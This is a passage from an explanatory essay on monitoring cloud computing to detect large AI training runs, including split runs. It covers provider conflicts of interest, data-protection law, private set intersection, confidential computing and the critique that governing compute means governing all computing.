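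Secret reports make mistakes harder to correct, because an innocent customer can't challenge a report it doesn't know about. Cloud companies might still want the secrecy that applies to banks' suspicious activity reports, so that a developer wouldn't know to delete evidence. Heim and colleagues suggest a process for appeals and corrections alongside any power to stop jobs.

### When the landlord is also a competitor

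Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out chips and also build AI models, which gives them two conflicts of interest. They can learn about a rival's plans from the records they keep for the regulator, and they have a reason to monitor their own projects less strictly.

The first problem is that cloud companies may learn sensitive information about AI developers, which can happen even without a monitoring law. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The staff had studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A duty to classify jobs and question customers would add to what providers know and give them an official reason to ask for such information.

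Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" when a provider and a developer belong to the same firm or have close financial ties. Both benefit from fast progress. An independent provider also has a conflict of interest, though a milder one, because the customer it should report may be one of its largest sources of income.

Heim and colleagues suggest outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They also mention licensing providers, or limiting the partnerships most likely to lead to collusion. A simpler first step would be to keep the monitoring staff and their data separate from the provider's own AI developers. Customers could not easily verify this separation, so someone outside the provider would have to.

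### A register of who is training

A single provider sees only its own customers. An investigator looking for a split run would most want a register that pooled records from all providers, but that register would also show who was training, when, and roughly how much computation they used.

Suppose the register shows that a company used 11,000 H100s for 100 days. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A competitor could then assume the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, so that D = 20N. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², and therefore

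N = √(3.8 × 10^25 / 120) ≈ 5.6 × 10^11

The competitor would guess that the model has about 560 billion parameters. The example uses the figures for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion, so the estimate is about 40% too high. The error could be much larger for a developer that departs further from the standard ratio. But even a rough size and a finishing date would help a competitor plan its own release, and an investor could trade on them.

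Governments could use the register for purposes other than monitoring. An intelligence agency could use it to choose which laboratories to hack, and officials could delay approvals to put pressure on companies they disliked. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns that hardware built to monitor the largest AI projects could also be used to "unreasonably surveil" people using the same hardware lawfully. Restricting access would reduce these risks, but keeping everyone's records in one place would still attract thieves.

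### Handing records to a government

In the United States, a cloud company may be freer to tell a competitor about a suspicious customer than to tell the government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986, which appears to cover companies that rent out accelerators over the internet, generally forbids them to volunteer customer records to a government agency, with exceptions such as when the customer consents or someone's life is in danger. The act doesn't stop a company from giving the same records to a private party, as long as they don't include the contents of files or messages. Contracts and other laws may still prevent it.

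An agency can use a subpoena to obtain a customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment. For more detailed records, which probably include telemetry, it normally needs a court order, and to get one it must show reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. The penalty for breaking California's SB 53 is civil, so an agency may be unable to get such an order when it suspects a developer has failed to report a run. Congress could remove this obstacle by requiring cloud companies to report.

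The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people's data rather than companies', so it covers a director's passport but not the number of chips a firm rents. A provider needs a legal basis for passing on personal data. A legal duty to report can be that basis only if it comes from EU or national law, so a US reporting rule would not be enough by itself. For other data held in Europe, the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining it in ways that would break EU or national law.

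Ownership records are sensitive too. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public, because it judged public access a serious interference with private life. Authorities with a specific need could still consult the registers, and a search for split runs would require something closer to that limited access.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 can compel American cloud companies to produce data stored abroad, while EU law may forbid the transfer. The EU's Court of Justice has overturned two agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy well enough. A lower EU court upheld a third in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. China also faces distrust, because a 2017 law obliges its companies and citizens to assist the country's intelligence work.

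Heim and colleagues propose that a cloud company report each customer from a US-allied country to that country's government, which would then share some information with Washington. This would avoid sending a French company's records directly to a US agency. But comparing records would take longer when a developer had split a run between companies in several countries.

The plan to check all foreign customers of US clouds drew criticism before the Commerce Department published its text in January 2024. Critics said that checking everyone would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make American clouds less competitive. Heim and colleagues summarise these objections, citing a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advised the US president. The objections are weaker against checking only the largest AI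 customers. Microsoft itself proposed identity checks for such customers in 2023.

### Reporting less

The simplest protection is to leave most customers out of the reports. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep detailed records to themselves and contact the authorities only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. A regulator could ask for summary figures without seeing the detailed records.

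A high reporting limit exposes fewer customers, but finding split runs requires a low one. Seferis and Fist propose a screening limit that is a hundredth of the threshold they want to enforce. A provider can do this first screening internally, but once two providers have to compare their customers, they must share information in some form about many customers below the legal threshold.

Coded identifiers, which Seferis and Fist recommend, protect customers less than they seem to. If the code is a hash of the company's name, someone with a copy of the business register can hash every name in it and look for a match. A secret code avoids this, but whoever assigned it can still trace it to the company. A very large customer may be recognisable anyway, because few companies rent 11,000 accelerators at a time.

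### Matching two customer lists

Heim and Egan proposed private set intersection as a way for providers to compare customer lists. For example, suppose provider A has two large customers, Lark and Heron, and provider B has Lark and Wren. Suppose also that both providers have already traced the owners and agreed on how to write each name.

1. Each provider turns its customers' names into numbers using the same public formula. Say Lark becomes 3, Heron 2 and Wren 5.
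2. Each chooses a secret key, which is 3 for A and 5 for B. It raises its numbers to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder.
3. They exchange the results. Each applies its own key to the other's numbers in the same way and returns them in the same order.
4. They compare the numbers that have been through both keys.

| Customer | Starting number | After the first key | After both keys |
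|---|---|---|---|
| Lark, from A's list | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Heron, from A's list | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Lark, from B's list | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Wren, from B's list | 5 | 20 | 19 |

Lark ends up as 12 on both lists because the order in which the keys are applied makes no difference. Provider A learns that Lark is also a large customer of B, and that B has one other large customer, but not that it is Wren. Provider B learns the same about A, but not that A's other large customer is Heron. Someone could easily work backwards from numbers this small, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

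The match doesn't show how much computing Lark used. If Lark used 6 × 10^24 FLOP at A and 7 × 10^24 at B, the total of 1.3 × 10^25 is above the European threshold of 10^25, but neither provider knows that. They could send both amounts to a regulator, or run a further cryptographic calculation that reveals only whether the total exceeds the threshold.

Even from a bare match, A learns that Lark also buys from a competitor, and A might change its prices in response. Sending the results only to the regulator would prevent this. A dishonest provider could also list companies that aren't its customers to find out whether they rent from B, so an auditor would have to check the lists. Heim and colleagues add that exchanging customer information between competitors may raise antitrust problems.

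The cryptography is well established. Google released software for this kind of matching in 2019 and has used similar methods to warn people about leaked passwords. No cloud company is publicly known to use such methods to look for split training runs. Tracing the owners beforehand is still the harder part.

### Jobs that the provider cannot see

Some customers want protection from the cloud company itself. Confidential computing provides it by running a job inside a sealed part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment. Data stays encrypted outside this environment, and the provider's staff and system software can't read what is inside. NVIDIA's H100 supports confidential computing, and several cloud companies sell it.

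Confidential computing is meant to hide a job from the cloud provider, which is also the company that is supposed to classify it. The driver that supplies the nine chip readings typically runs inside the sealed environment too, so the provider would depend on the tenant to pass them on. NVIDIA also turns off the H100's more detailed performance counters in this mode, because an attacker might use them to infer what the job is doing. This is another reason not to assume chip measurements are harmless.

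Even when a tenant uses confidential computing, the provider knows how many chips the tenant ordered and for how long, and it can measure power at the rack and traffic at the edge of the cluster. A ban on confidential computing would therefore deprive customers such as hospitals of important protection while giving monitors only part of the information they need.

The same technology could also replace some of the provider's monitoring. In hardware attestation, the chip uses a secret key built in at the factory to sign a statement about the software it is running, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Today's chips can use these statements to prove that they are genuine and that the sealed mode is on. In principle, an approved program inside the environment could count a job's operations and sign the total without revealing the code or the data.

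Heim and colleagues describe auditing training jobs as less explored than auditing finished models. One method they cite for checking training data still requires the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier. According to Ansari, treaty proposals depend on privacy-preserving verification, among other mechanisms that don't yet exist in a form governments could rely on.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training after the fact. Each chip would occasionally save a hashed snapshot of the weights in its memory. The owner would keep a record of the whole run and later prove to an inspector that the recorded training would have produced those snapshots, without disclosing the model or its data. This would help with sequential splits, because whoever used a second account to continue training from half-trained weights would have to show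 where those weights came from. Shavit says the design has unsolved problems, and many chips already sold lack the security features it needs.

| Protection | What it keeps private | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only above a limit | Smaller customers | Long used in banking; no general version for computing |
| Coded identifiers | Names, from people without the key | Ordinary technology; no shared register of cloud customers |
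| Encrypted matching | Customers that the two lists don't share | Working software; no known use for split runs |
| Attestation of the chip and its settings | Code and data | On sale |
| Attestation of how much training took place | Code, data and weights | Research only |

### Whether governing compute means governing all computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that what people call AI is a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, and that "AI" is not a useful name for what is to be governed. *It's just distributed computing* traces primitive forms of AI back to the 1950s. If there is no clear line between AI and other computing, a government that wants to control AI has to control computing in general, which Mueller sees as a dangerous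 centralisation of power.

Supporters of compute monitoring reply that they can limit it by size. Heim and colleagues want to monitor only the few companies able to train frontier models. Shavit would monitor specialised data-centre chips but not personal computers, calling the policing of people's own machines "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He accepts that small training runs would escape monitoring, and considers this an advantage because it limits what an authoritarian government could do with the system.

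The reply works well for an undivided run on 29,000 H100s, because very little other computing work resembles one. It works less well when a developer can split a large run into small parts, because monitors then have to look at every customer who rents about as much computing as one part uses. The earlier estimate of honest customers assumed that cloud companies rent out the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s to customers other than the leading developers. The size of those customers' orders is a guess, but it determines how many of them a scheme would cover.

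| Size of each order | Customers covered | Cost of one order for a year at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1,200 | $17.5 million |
| 100 H100s | 12,000 | $1.75 million |
| 16 H100s | 75,000 | $280,000 |

The last row matches the small sites in the simulations of widely scattered training. One server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips is slightly faster than 16 H100s, so a rule at that level would reach university departments, hospitals and small companies. It would also burden some lawful uses of the training methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* lists better privacy and less concentrated power among the possible benefits of these methods.

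Even 75,000 business customers are a small fraction of the world's computing users, so Mueller's conclusion goes too far for any scheme seriously proposed. But he is right that the boundary is hard to maintain. Better low-communication training allows runs to be split into smaller parts, and more efficient algorithms lower the amount of computation worth regulating. To keep catching every split run, a government would have to lower its limits repeatedly. To keep the promise that monitoring will cover only very large users, it would have to fix a limit and accept that some runs split into many small parts will go undetected.
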